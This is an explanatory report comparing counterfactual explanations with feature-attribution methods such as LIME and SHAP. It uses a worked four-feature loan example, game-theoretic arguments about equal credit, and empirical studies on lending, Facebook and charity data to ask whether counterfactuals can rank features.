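# Counterfactual explanations and per-feature importance scores: what each tells, and whether counterfactuals can rank features

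## Lists of changes and per-feature scores

Counterfactual explanations and feature attributions are two common ways to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A counterfactual explanation is a list of changes to the input that would have led to a different outcome. A feature attribution divides the output among the input variables, giving each one a number. Researchers developed both for models too complicated to read directly, such as large neural networks. Many of the methods work by feeding the model altered inputs and recording the outputs, without looking inside the model.

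Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, imagine an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Those two facts are a complete counterfactual explanation. An attribution instead gives each feature a score, which can be shown as a bar chart. In a credit example from Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, the method credits the size of the loan with raising the estimated probability of default by roughly 2.5%. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish the two kinds of explanation by the questions they answer. The answer to "Why was Alice refused?" gives the factors behind the refusal, and the answer to "Why wasn't she approved?" gives what would have had to be different.

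### A loan model with four features

In an invented example, a lender's model adds up points from four features (input variables) and approves anyone who reaches 60. Each feature has two possible values. One applicant has 40 points, with the worse value on all four features.

| Feature | Points the better value would add | Share of past applicants with the better value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 0.2 |
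| Credit history | 9 | 0.6 |
| Debt | 8 | 0.5 |
| Savings | 3 | 0.5 |

The last column matters only for methods that compare the applicant with other people. We assume the four features vary independently, so knowing someone's income doesn't help predict their credit history.

The points total is the model's *score*. The lender makes the *decision* by comparing the score with the threshold of 60. In the small model, better savings alone would raise the score to 43, and the applicant would still be rejected. In practice, the decision can also depend on more than the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a lender that estimates the probability of default, uses it to calculate the expected profit, and only then applies a cut-off, so a risky applicant may still get a loan if the interest rate is high.

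The applicant as they stand is the *factual*. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the applicant that receives the other decision. Better income together with lower debt makes one, with exactly 60 points. Changing all four features makes another, with 72 points, but half of that list is padding. To rule out padding, Fernández-Loría and colleagues require an explanation to be *irreducible*. Write $C$ for the decision, $x$ for the factual, and $x[E]$ for the same applicant after the features in a set $E$ have moved to their new values. Then $E$ is an explanation if

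$$C(x[E]) \neq C(x) \quad\text{and}\quad C(x[E']) = C(x)\ \text{ for every proper subset } E' \subset E.$$

A counterfactual explanation here is a set of changes that flips the decision, when no smaller part of the set would. One such explanation for a real credit denial lists two features, the upper and lower ends of the applicant's FICO range (FICO is an American credit score). Both were below average, and by this definition changing only one of them would not have flipped the decision.

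The definition doesn't specify which new values the features take. Fernández-Loría and colleagues often use the population average, which suits a manager who wants to know why the system rejected someone but may not help an applicant who needs a target. Amgoud and Cooper make the related point that "if the income were not this" and "if the income were that" are different claims when a feature has several alternative values. The loan example avoids both complications by giving each feature a single better value.

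The applicant is 20 points short, and no single feature is worth 20. Income and debt together bring exactly 20, and income and history bring 21. The other pairs all fail: history and debt bring 17, income and savings 15, history and savings 12, debt and savings 11. Among the sets of three, only debt, history and savings does not already contain a working pair, and 8 + 9 + 3 makes exactly 20. So there are three irreducible sets:

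- {income, debt}
- {income, history}
- {debt, history, savings}

We call each of these a *flip set*, meaning a set of features whose change can alter the decision, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that ability. A flip set need not have the fewest possible members. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish these two conditions because some explainers minimise the number of changes instead. That would exclude {debt, history, savings}, even though it is the only route to a loan for an applicant who cannot raise their income.

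The name adapts "flipset", a term from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), where it means the whole set of options, not a single option. The paper's example gives a rejected applicant three options: go from five credit cards to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

All of these sets belong to one applicant. Another applicant who already has the better income, but is otherwise the same, has 52 points and needs only 8 more, so changing either debt or history alone would be enough. The flip sets for this person are therefore {debt} and {history}, although the model is the same. Explanations of a single prediction are *local*, and explanations of the model's behaviour across all inputs are *global*. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can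 be important globally but not in a particular case, or the reverse.

Amgoud and Cooper give an example in which one outcome has a global reason and another does not. A toy classifier picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach exactly when the day is hot, so heat is a global reason for the beach. It picks the mountain either for a climber in mild weather or for a skier in freezing weather. These two cases share no value, so the mountain has no global reason of this kind. The climber's mild-day outing still has two local reasons, the temperature and the activity, because any change to either one would lead to a different outing.

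### Searching for a nearby input

Checking every combination works for four features with two values each. Real inputs include quantities such as income, which can take any value in a range, and there the usual approach is to search. Wachter and colleagues turn the training of a model around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for an $x'$ that solves

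$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $f_w$ is the trained model with weights $w$, $x$ is the factual, and $y'$ is the output that the counterfactual should reach. The squared term penalises missing that target, the distance $d$ penalises straying from the factual, and $\lambda$ sets how much the target counts. In practice the procedure solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because the search can get stuck in a local optimum. The different solutions it reaches can serve as a varied set of counterfactuals. Nearly a decade later, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) still presents changing the output at the lowest cost as the classic definition of a counterfactual.

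Much depends on $d$. As a sensible first choice Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how widely the feature ranges across the data. Dividing by it makes a given change cheap in a feature that varies a lot between people and expensive in one that hardly varies. Summing absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the list short.

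One of their experiments shows how much this choice can change the result. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would make the prediction exactly average. One student, predicted to do slightly better than average, had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they scaled each feature by its spread, it returned 3.0 and 34.0. Both runs restricted the race variable to its two legitimate values, because without that restriction the search returned fractions such as 0.3. A reader would conclude from the first result alone that the prediction depended mainly on earlier grades, and from the second alone that it depended mainly on the exam.

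The same happens in the loan example. If every change counts as one unit, {income, debt} and {income, history} tie for the lowest total, at two. If a better income counts as three units and every other change still counts as one, both of those sets total four, and {debt, history, savings} has the lowest total, at three, even though the points are unchanged.

Ustun and colleagues object that the distance-based search may propose changing something a person cannot change, such as age. For linear models they replace the distance with an explicit cost and restrict the search to a set $A(x)$ of actions open to that person:

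$$\min_a\ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a) = +1,\ \ a \in A(x).$$

A standard integer-programming solver then either finds the easiest such action or proves that none exists. The proof is useful because when another method finds no action, the applicant may still have one that the search missed. But the researchers also acknowledge that the actions do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction. If so, a list of such actions is probably a poor guide to which features mattered most.

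### Attributions from a local fit

An attribution starts from a different idea, which is to replace the complicated model with a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that six existing methods all fit one template,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

in which $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present (has the factual's value) and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the number that the user sees. The methods differ in how they choose the $\phi_i$.

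LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, chooses them by curve fitting. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text at random, and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results by minimising

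$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which pieces of the original it retains, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A limit on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation readable. The model as a whole may be wildly curved. LIME needs it to be roughly straight only in the neighbourhood of this input, and where even that fails there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

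Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word scores showed that the classifier was relying on a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

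For tables of numbers, the standard LIME software first cuts each feature's range into bins (four by default), so each score applies to a statement such as "debt is between these two values". In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what this version computes when the number of samples is large. If the model is linear, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, and features that a model ignores get a score of zero. But LIME can produce misleading artefacts on models that split the input space into boxes, as decision trees do. For some neighbourhood widths, a feature's score can also drop to zero.

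The loan score is a plain sum, so a linear fit reproduces it exactly. With no penalty on the coefficients, the scores for the applicant's current values are −12 for income, −9 for history, −8 for debt and −3 for savings, which ranks income first.

### Shapley values and the baseline

The attribution method in widest use rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call it the de facto standard. Imagine the features joining one at a time, and credit each with the change in the model's output at the moment it joins. The credit may depend on who joined earlier, so take the average over every possible order. For $d$ features in total, feature $i$ receives

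$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_x(S \cup \{i\}) - v_x(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features that could join before $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. $v_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have the factual's values.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed, applies this rule to predictions. Their main theoretical result is that, among attributions that fit the additive template, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores and the starting value $\phi_0$ must add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must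 not fall. LIME's hand-picked weights generally violate the first or third condition, and they derive the weights that would fix this. Computing the values exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ combinations, which is easy for four features but infeasible for forty, so practical tools sample the combinations.

A model cannot usually run with a feature missing, however. Something has to fill the gap, and that something is the *baseline*, or background data. In SHAP's usual form the filler comes from a set of other people. For the loan applicant, take the past applicants. Their average score is

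$$40 + 12(0.2) + 9(0.6) + 8(0.5) + 3(0.5) = 53.3.$$

Revealing the applicant's features one by one lowers the expected score from 53.3 to the applicant's 40 points. Low income lowers it by 2.4, to 50.9. Poor credit history then lowers it by 5.4, debt by 4.0 and lack of savings by 1.5. Because the score is a plain sum, each feature lowers it by the same amount in any order, so there is no need to average over orders. The SHAP values are therefore −5.4 for credit history, −4.0 for debt, −2.4 for income and −1.5 for savings.

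Income ranked first in the linear fit but now ranks third. The model still gives it more points than any other feature, but four in five past applicants also had the worse income, so it accounts for little of this applicant's distance from the average. Comparing the applicant instead with a single reference person who has all four better values changes the SHAP values to −12, −9, −8 and −3, and income ranks first again. None of these results is wrong; they differ because they compare the same applicant with different people.

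Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight published variants. Some fill in the features not yet revealed from a fixed reference input, and some draw them from the whole dataset. Others draw only from records that resemble the factual on the features already revealed, because features such as income and savings tend to go together in real populations. Some variants even use counterfactuals as the baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that a different background dataset changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so a larger sample from the wrong background will not help.

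### From lists to rankings

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) notes that attribution charts conventionally sort features by the absolute size of their scores. Counterfactuals have no such convention. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) gives the example of a credit card applicant who would succeed at age 28 instead of 20 and on a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200, and points out that the statement doesn't show which change did more. Ranking the changes by their SHAP values doesn't resolve this, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, while the counterfactual concerns the difference between the applicant and an approved version of the same applicant. In the loan example, these differences are 13.3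 points and at least 20 points, respectively.

Researchers still try to rank features with counterfactuals. *FLEX* (2025) and *CID* (2025) generate many counterfactuals and turn them into importance scores. These scores need not match those from attribution methods. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that counterfactual and attribution methods often rank features differently on income and credit data.

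Some of that disagreement may come from the word "influence", which can mean an effect on the score or an effect on the decision. Credit history is worth one point more than debt, so it ranks higher by effect on the score. But swapping "debt" and "history" throughout the flip sets gives the same three sets, so the two features are interchangeable for this applicant's decision. The question is whether lists like these can rank features by influence, and if so, by which kind.

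## Why one counterfactual gives equal credit to every feature it changes

If influence means influence on the decision, a single irreducible counterfactual cannot rank its features, because they all come out equal. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $E$ be a flip set with $K$ features, and treat the $K$ changes as players in a game. A group $S$ of changes wins if making those changes, and no others, flips the decision:

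$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(x[S]) \neq C(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad S \subseteq E.$$

Changing every feature in $E$ flips the decision, so $v(E) = 1$. Because $E$ is irreducible, changing any smaller group $S$ of those features does not, so $v(S) = 0$. A game that only the full set of players can win is a *unanimity game*. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) gives the Shapley value of each indispensable player in such a game as 1 divided by the number of indispensable players, and that of any other player as zero.

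The Shapley formula shows why. The difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is zero unless $S$ already contains every change in $E$ except $i$. Only one group fits that description, and it has $K-1$ members, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{(K-1)!\;0!}{K!}\,(1 - 0) = \frac{1}{K}.$$

In other words, all the credit in any one order goes to the change that comes last, and each change comes last equally often.

For {income, debt}, if income improves first, the applicant goes from 40 points to 52 and is still refused until lower debt brings the total to 60. If debt improves first, the applicant goes from 40 to 48, and better income then brings the total to 60. The feature that improves second is decisive, so each feature is decisive in one of the two orders and gets one half. Income adds 12 points and debt adds 8, but the split is equal because $v$ records only wins and losses. It would still be equal if better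 income were worth 19 points and lower debt only 1. In {debt, history, savings}, each feature gets one third, although history is worth three times as many points as savings.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a similar example with three features, in which the only counterfactual explanation is to change the first two together. The Shapley values for the decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They calculate these in the opposite direction, starting from default values and restoring the real ones, so the credit goes to whichever of the two features is restored first. Reversing every order makes that feature the last of the two to change, but the averages over all orders stay the same.

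The tie doesn't depend much on the choice of the Shapley value. Feys lists the four conditions that single it out, and one of them, symmetry, is enough to produce the tie because it requires interchangeable players to get equal shares. Another, efficiency, only makes the shares add up to the total. The Banzhaf value, a rival rule that averages a player's contributions over groups instead of orders, lacks efficiency. It gives debt, history and savings a quarter each, because each is decisive in one of the four possible groups of the other two. The three features still tie, although their shares now add up to three quarters.

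Giving the features unequal credit requires giving up symmetry. *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (2026) examines rules that do this. They can value indispensable players differently, even giving all the credit to one of them. But someone has to supply the weights, because knowing that both changes together flip the decision, and that neither does alone, gives no reason to favour income over debt.

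### Responsibility

Research on causation arrives at the same number by another route. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote was a cause. Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before this one mattered. If $N$ is the smallest such number, the degree of responsibility is

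$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has responsibility 1. These numbers are not shares of a total, since the six winning voters' responsibilities add up to six.

For a single flip set, the two measures give the same result. Our applicant's income becomes decisive only after debt has improved, so $N = 1$ and income's responsibility is one half. With $K$ changes, each becomes decisive only after the other $K-1$ have been made, so each has responsibility $1/K$.

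*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) defines a feature's responsibility score as 1 divided by the number of features changed in the smallest irreducible counterfactual that contains it, or zero if none does. The score does not depend on the new values: "what matters here is what is intervened, and not how". If raising income would flip a decision by itself, income has responsibility 1 whether the raise needed is £1,000 or £100,000.

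The responsibility score can separate features that belong to sets of different sizes. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) describes an 18-year-old plumber whose loan application would succeed if only his age changed to 25, so age has responsibility 1. A higher income would work only together with a move from Harlem to Brooklyn, so income has responsibility one half. But every feature that can flip the decision alone gets the same score of 1. Bertossi points out that 25 might be the only age that works, and finds it more reasonable to average over the possible values. In this report's loan example, debt and history are each enough alone for the applicant who already has the better income, so both have responsibility 1, even though history adds one point more.

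### The complaint about equal treatment

Meulemeester and colleagues consider this equal credit one of the two major drawbacks of counterfactual explanations, along with a lack of charts. They call it the "isonomic" view of feature changes, from the Greek for equality before the law.

This is a fair complaint about the score, because a change worth 19 points and a change worth 1 look alike in the list, and someone checking whether a model behaves sensibly would want to know which is which. It's less convincing as a complaint about the decision. Their own definition of a counterfactual requires irreducibility, so the changes in it have equal power over the decision. A chart with unequal bars measures the effect on the score, so it doesn't correct that result.

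The complaint leaves out another limit, which is that the equal shares cover only the features in the list. For the same applicant and the same model, credit history gets nothing from {income, debt} and one half from {income, history}. Wachter and colleagues give a more serious example. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In their law school experiment, after they restricted race to its two valid values, the published counterfactuals changed race for the black students but not for the white students, so a white student could not tell from such an explanation that the model used race.

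### The size of a change

The size of each change can't settle the tie between features, because it depends on how they are scaled. In their original units, $7,500 and one year have no natural order. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) considers lenders that rescale features using their own data. One lender might treat $5,000 of annual income as equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor with different training data treats $10,000 as equivalent. If a counterfactual adds $7,500 of income and one year of employment, the income change is the larger of the two on the first lender's scale (one and a half years' worth) but the smaller on the competitor's (three quarters of a year's worth), even though the applicant and the required changes are the same.

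Percentiles remove the units, and Ustun and colleagues use them to measure the difficulty of an action by comparing where a person stands in the population before and after it. In their example of a rejected applicant, the cut in debt is over a thousand times larger in raw numbers than the cut in credit cards. But if most people hold three or four cards and few have debts between the old balance and the new one, the card change could move someone past half the population and the debt change past only a tenth. Percentiles are useful for judging how unusual a change would be, but they depend on how people differ from one another, not on how the model responds to the change.

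Ranking features by the size of their change can mislead even when they share a unit. Suppose another model awards one point for each extra $1,000 of income and one point for each $100 of debt repaid. An applicant who is 20 points short could get there with $10,000 more income and $1,000 less debt. Each change adds 10 points and neither is enough alone, so they contribute equally to both the score and the decision. The income change is ten times larger only because the model is less sensitive to each dollar of income. A large required change can therefore be a sign of low sensitivity to a feature, but a ranking by size would put that feature first.

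### What the list contains that a score does not

The sizes of the changes are still useful, since they show the applicant what to aim for. Barocas and colleagues contrast a counterfactual in which income is $5,000 higher with the reasons that American lenders usually give, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The official guidance even allows a lender to cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Like these reasons, an importance score for income contains no target.

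A flip set also guarantees that its changes, made together, reverse the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a credit denial in which income and loan amount have the largest importance weights. The applicant can't tell from these weights whether changing one would be enough, whether both must change, or whether changing both would still fall short. Our applicant can tell from the set {income, debt} and its target values that both must change and nothing else has to. Converting the set into "one half each" loses this information.

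The guarantee holds only if everything else stays the same. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who raises their income by moving to a better-paid job. The move also resets their length of employment, another feature in the model, so the lender may turn them down again. The applicant couldn't have foreseen this from the list of changes, because length of employment wasn't on it.

### Four ways to break the tie

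To rank the features in a flip set, a researcher needs information that the set doesn't contain. The main candidates are the model's numeric score, other counterfactuals, a probability distribution over feature values, and a measure of how hard each feature is to change. The resulting rankings measure different things and can put income and debt in different orders.

The numeric score shows how far each change moves the applicant towards the threshold. Income contributes 12 of the 20 missing points and debt contributes 8, so income ranks first, with 60% of the movement. Meulemeester and colleagues' CounterShapley method uses this idea, applying the Shapley formula to the score instead of the decision. It needs the score, which a lender that releases only approvals and refusals doesn't provide.

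Other counterfactuals help show how much a feature matters across all the ways of getting the loan. If we apply Bertossi's responsibility score to all three of our applicant's flip sets, savings falls to one third, because its only set has three members. Income, debt and history stay tied at one half. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains why such ties persist. In its example, players 1 and 3 can bring about an outcome together, and so can players 2 and 3. All three have responsibility one half, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs, because the measure uses only the size of the smallest set containing each player. Indices that take every set into account can break such ties. When there are too many flip sets to list, methods such as *FLEX* count how often each feature changes in a sample of counterfactuals. The size of a change still affects these counts,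 because the user of *FLEX* chooses how far a continuous feature must move before it counts as changed.

A probability distribution over feature values lets us calculate how likely a change in one feature is to flip the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines a feature's score as the probability that a random feasible change to that feature alone produces the desired prediction. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. Getting a guarantor always reverses the refusal, so that feature scores 1. Having two loans or none also reverses it, but having one does not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Simple responsibility would give both features a score of 1.

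Every one of these scores is zero for our applicant, because no single change is enough for approval. Bertossi's generalised responsibility score avoids this by making one of the two changes first and then varying the other. If the applicant has the lower debt and we draw an income at random from the past applicants, 20% of the draws lead to approval. If they have the better income and we draw a debt level instead, 50% do. Debt now ranks first, the reverse of the ranking by points, because fewer past applicants have the better income, even though it adds more points.

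The remaining candidate, cost, measures how much effort a change takes the applicant. With the costs used earlier, three units for a better income and one for lower debt, lowering debt is easier. Fernández-Loría and colleagues combine cost with the score, searching first for changes that move the score most per unit of cost. By that measure, lowering debt adds 8 points per unit and raising income adds 4. Barocas and colleagues regard cost as the most sensible common scale for someone who has to act on an explanation, but they stress that it varies from person to person. An applicant who could get a raise only through six months of gruelling work might do better to wait six months and qualify on length of employment.

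They also point out that when changes are ranked by difficulty, the purpose of the explanation determines which end of the ranking matters. Someone who wants advice should see the easiest changes first, but someone who wants to know what counted against them may need to see the difficult or impossible ones, because a list of easy changes could hide that the decision depended largely on race.

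## What per-feature scores leave out about a decision

Turning a flip set into equal shares loses the guarantee that its changes, made together, reverse the decision. A list of scores alone also generally isn't enough to work out which changes would reverse the decision, even if the scores measure effects on the decision itself and not on the points it is based on.

### Three models with the same scores

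Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate this with three small models. Each has three yes-or-no features, and in the case to be explained all three equal 1. Changing a feature sets it to 0, and the system makes the positive decision whenever the score is at least 1. One of the models, which came up briefly in the previous section, has the score

$$\hat{Y}_1 = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3.$$

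With every feature at 1, the score is 22. A feature's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds when the features are switched from 0 to 1 one at a time, taken over all possible orders. $A_3$ adds 20 points if it comes last, 10 if it comes second and nothing if it comes first, which averages to 10. $A_1$ adds 1 point if it comes before $A_3$ and 11 if it comes after, which averages to 6, and the same is true of $A_2$. So $A_3$ has the largest Shapley value, but it never affects the decision. It adds points only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is already on, and either of those is enough to bring the score to 1. The only way to reverse the decision is to switch off both $A_1$ and $A_2$.

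The obvious repair is to calculate Shapley values for the decision, counting 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. $A_3$ then gets 0, as it should, and the other two features get 0.5 each. But two more models get exactly the same values:

$$\hat{Y}_2 = A_1A_2, \qquad \hat{Y}_3 = (A_1 + A_2)(1 - A_3) - A_1A_2(2 - 3A_3).$$

| Model's score | Shapley values for the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
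|---|---|---|
| $\hat{Y}_1$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $\{A_1, A_2\}$ |
| $\hat{Y}_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $\{A_1\}$ and $\{A_2\}$ |
| $\hat{Y}_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $\{A_1\}$, $\{A_2\}$ and $\{A_3\}$ |

Under $\hat{Y}_2$, switching off either $A_1$ or $A_2$ makes the product zero. Under $\hat{Y}_3$, the decision is positive when only $A_1$ is on, only $A_2$ is on, or all three are on, so when all three are on, switching off any one reverses it. $A_3$ still gets a score of 0, because switching it on makes the decision positive in two of the six orders and negative in two others. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that flaws in SHAP scores can mislead human decision makers.

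Since three different collections of flip sets share one list of scores, no procedure can recover the sets from the list. $\hat{Y}_3$ is less realistic than the other two models because it relies on an odd rule by which having $A_1$ is enough but having both $A_1$ and $A_2$ is not. In our loan model an improvement never hurts, so no contributions cancel, and a decision-level score of zero would mean that the feature belongs to no flip set. But $\hat{Y}_1$ and $\hat{Y}_2$ have the same scores without any odd rule, even though one requires both changes and the other requires only one of the two. Both situations are common.

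### Which pairs would get the loan

Our loan applicant's four improvements can be made in 24 possible orders. In each order, we credit the improvement that brings the total to 60. Savings gets the credit only when it comes third, after debt and history, which happens in two orders. Debt gets it in six orders: two where it comes second, after income, two where it comes third, after income and savings, and two where it comes third, after history and savings. History also gets six, and income gets the remaining ten. The decision-level Shapley values are therefore 10/24 for income, 6/24 each for debt and history, and 2/24 for savings.

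The Shapley values rank the features better than responsibility does, which left income, debt and history tied. They take every flip set into account, and income belongs to both of the pairs that change the decision.

But they don't show which pairs those are. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold from 60 to 55, leaving the applicant 15 points short. Income and savings together add exactly 15 points, and debt and history add 17, so either pair is now enough. The flip sets become {income, debt}, {income, history}, {income, savings} and {debt, history}. The Shapley values are still 10/24, 6/24, 6/24 and 2/24. The two orders in which savings flips the decision are now those where it comes second, right after income.

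All four improvements together add 32 points, so a set adds at least 15 exactly when the features outside it add at most 17. No combination adds 18 or 19 points, so a set is enough at the threshold of 55 exactly when the features it leaves out would not be enough at the threshold of 60. The feature that tips the decision in one order at 55 therefore tips it in the reverse order at 60, so the scores, which average over all orders, are the same at both thresholds. An applicant who knew only the scores couldn't tell whether better income and savings would be enough.

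### Scores for pairs and groups

Per-feature scores leave out how changes combine, so a natural remedy is to score combinations as well. An *interaction score* measures what two changes do together beyond what each does alone. In the simplest version, a change or set of changes counts as 1 if it reverses the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A pair's score is its count minus the counts for its two members. These scores distinguish the three models. The pair $A_1$ and $A_2$ gets $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ under $\hat{Y}_1$, where both changes are necessary, and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ under $\hat{Y}_2$, where either is enough. Under $\hat{Y}_3$, changing $A_1$ and $A_3$ together leaves the decision as it was, though either change alone reverses it, so that pair gets $0 - 1 - 1 = -2$ even though $A_3$ has a Shapley value of zero.

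In the loan example with the threshold at 60, the same calculation gives 1 to {income, debt} and {income, history} and 0 to every other pair, which is exactly right. It misses {debt, history, savings}, because that set has three members. Extending the subtraction to larger sets fills the gap. If $I$, $H$, $D$ and $S$ equal 1 when income, history, debt and savings improve and 0 otherwise, then the applicant gets the loan exactly when

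$$ID + IH + DHS - IDH - IDHS = 1.$$

A complete set of interaction scores is the decision rule written in another form, so it keeps all the information but does not summarise it. Four features allow 15 such scores, and twelve allow 4,095.

One can keep the list short by scoring only pairs with the Shapley interaction index, which averages each pair's interaction over the groups that the other features could form. For our applicant, this index gives 1/6 to income and debt, but also 1/6 to debt and savings, which together add only 11 points. When the threshold falls to 55, the sign of every pair's index reverses. So the index reflects the change that the individual scores don't, but an applicant still can't tell from it which pairs are sufficient, because it averages over situations in which other features have already changed.

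*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead assigns scores to groups of features. It proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped scores. A group resembles a flip set more than a single feature does, but its score measures its contribution to the output, and even a large contribution may not be enough to reverse a decision.

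### Loans, Likes and donations

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also looked for these problems in real data, using simulated decision systems. For a lending study, they used 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default from twelve features, and their simulated lender refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. SHAP, applied to the decision, ranked the loan amount first in all four refusals they examined in detail.

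The counterfactuals, which replaced feature values with population averages, varied much more. One applicant had six. A smaller loan was enough by itself to change the decision, and the other five combined a higher income with one or two other changes, such as a longer credit history. A second applicant with the same top-ranked features had fifteen, one of which was a higher income alone. The two applicants shared only one counterfactual, the smaller loan.

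The researchers then restricted the second applicant's explanation to loan amount and income. Each feature scored 0.5, and changing either one would have been enough. When they lowered the maximum acceptable risk by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but each feature still scored 0.5. So the ambiguity in the constructed models also arises with real loans.

The counterfactuals in this study also have a weakness, because flip sets depend on the choice of replacement values, much as SHAP values depend on the baseline. When the researchers replaced the averages with values typical of similar approved applicants, the excess in the first applicant's loan amount fell from $16,122 to $123, while the income shortfall grew from $9,065 to $32,568. Low income became the only explanation for three of the four refusals.

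Their second study used Facebook data on 587,745 Americans. A model used Likes on 10,822 pages to predict who was over 50, and a fictitious advertiser targeted the 1% with the highest probabilities. One of the people targeted was a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. The researchers ran SHAP five times with 4,100 samples each time, and only Paul McCartney's page made the top three in every run. Getting a consistent top three took eight times as many samples. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found five pages. Removing the user's Like from any one of them would have prevented the targeting.

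Running SHAP five times for each of 500 targeted users took about an hour, while finding one counterfactual for each took about 15 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because finding one counterfactual is a smaller job than estimating every score five times. The unstable rankings came from too little sampling, so they reflect a practical problem with SHAP rather than a limit on what scores can express.

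A study of charity mailings combined two models, one predicting whether a household would donate and the other predicting how much. The simulated charity multiplied the two predictions and wrote to the 5% of households with the highest expected donations. For one household, the two models' top five features had only one in common, and neither ranking explained why the household was sent a letter. All six counterfactual explanations included the household's average past gift, even though this feature had a negative SHAP value in the model for the amount. The researchers attribute this to positive and negative effects cancelling out, as under $\hat{Y}_3$. But that SHAP value was for one model's prediction, not for the final decision that the counterfactuals explained. The example therefore supports explaining the decision directly more than it shows a flaw in decision-level scores.

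The detailed comparisons cover four loans, one Facebook user and one household. They show that the problems occur in practice, but estimating how often would require testing many more decisions, for example by checking whether the top-ranked features are necessary.

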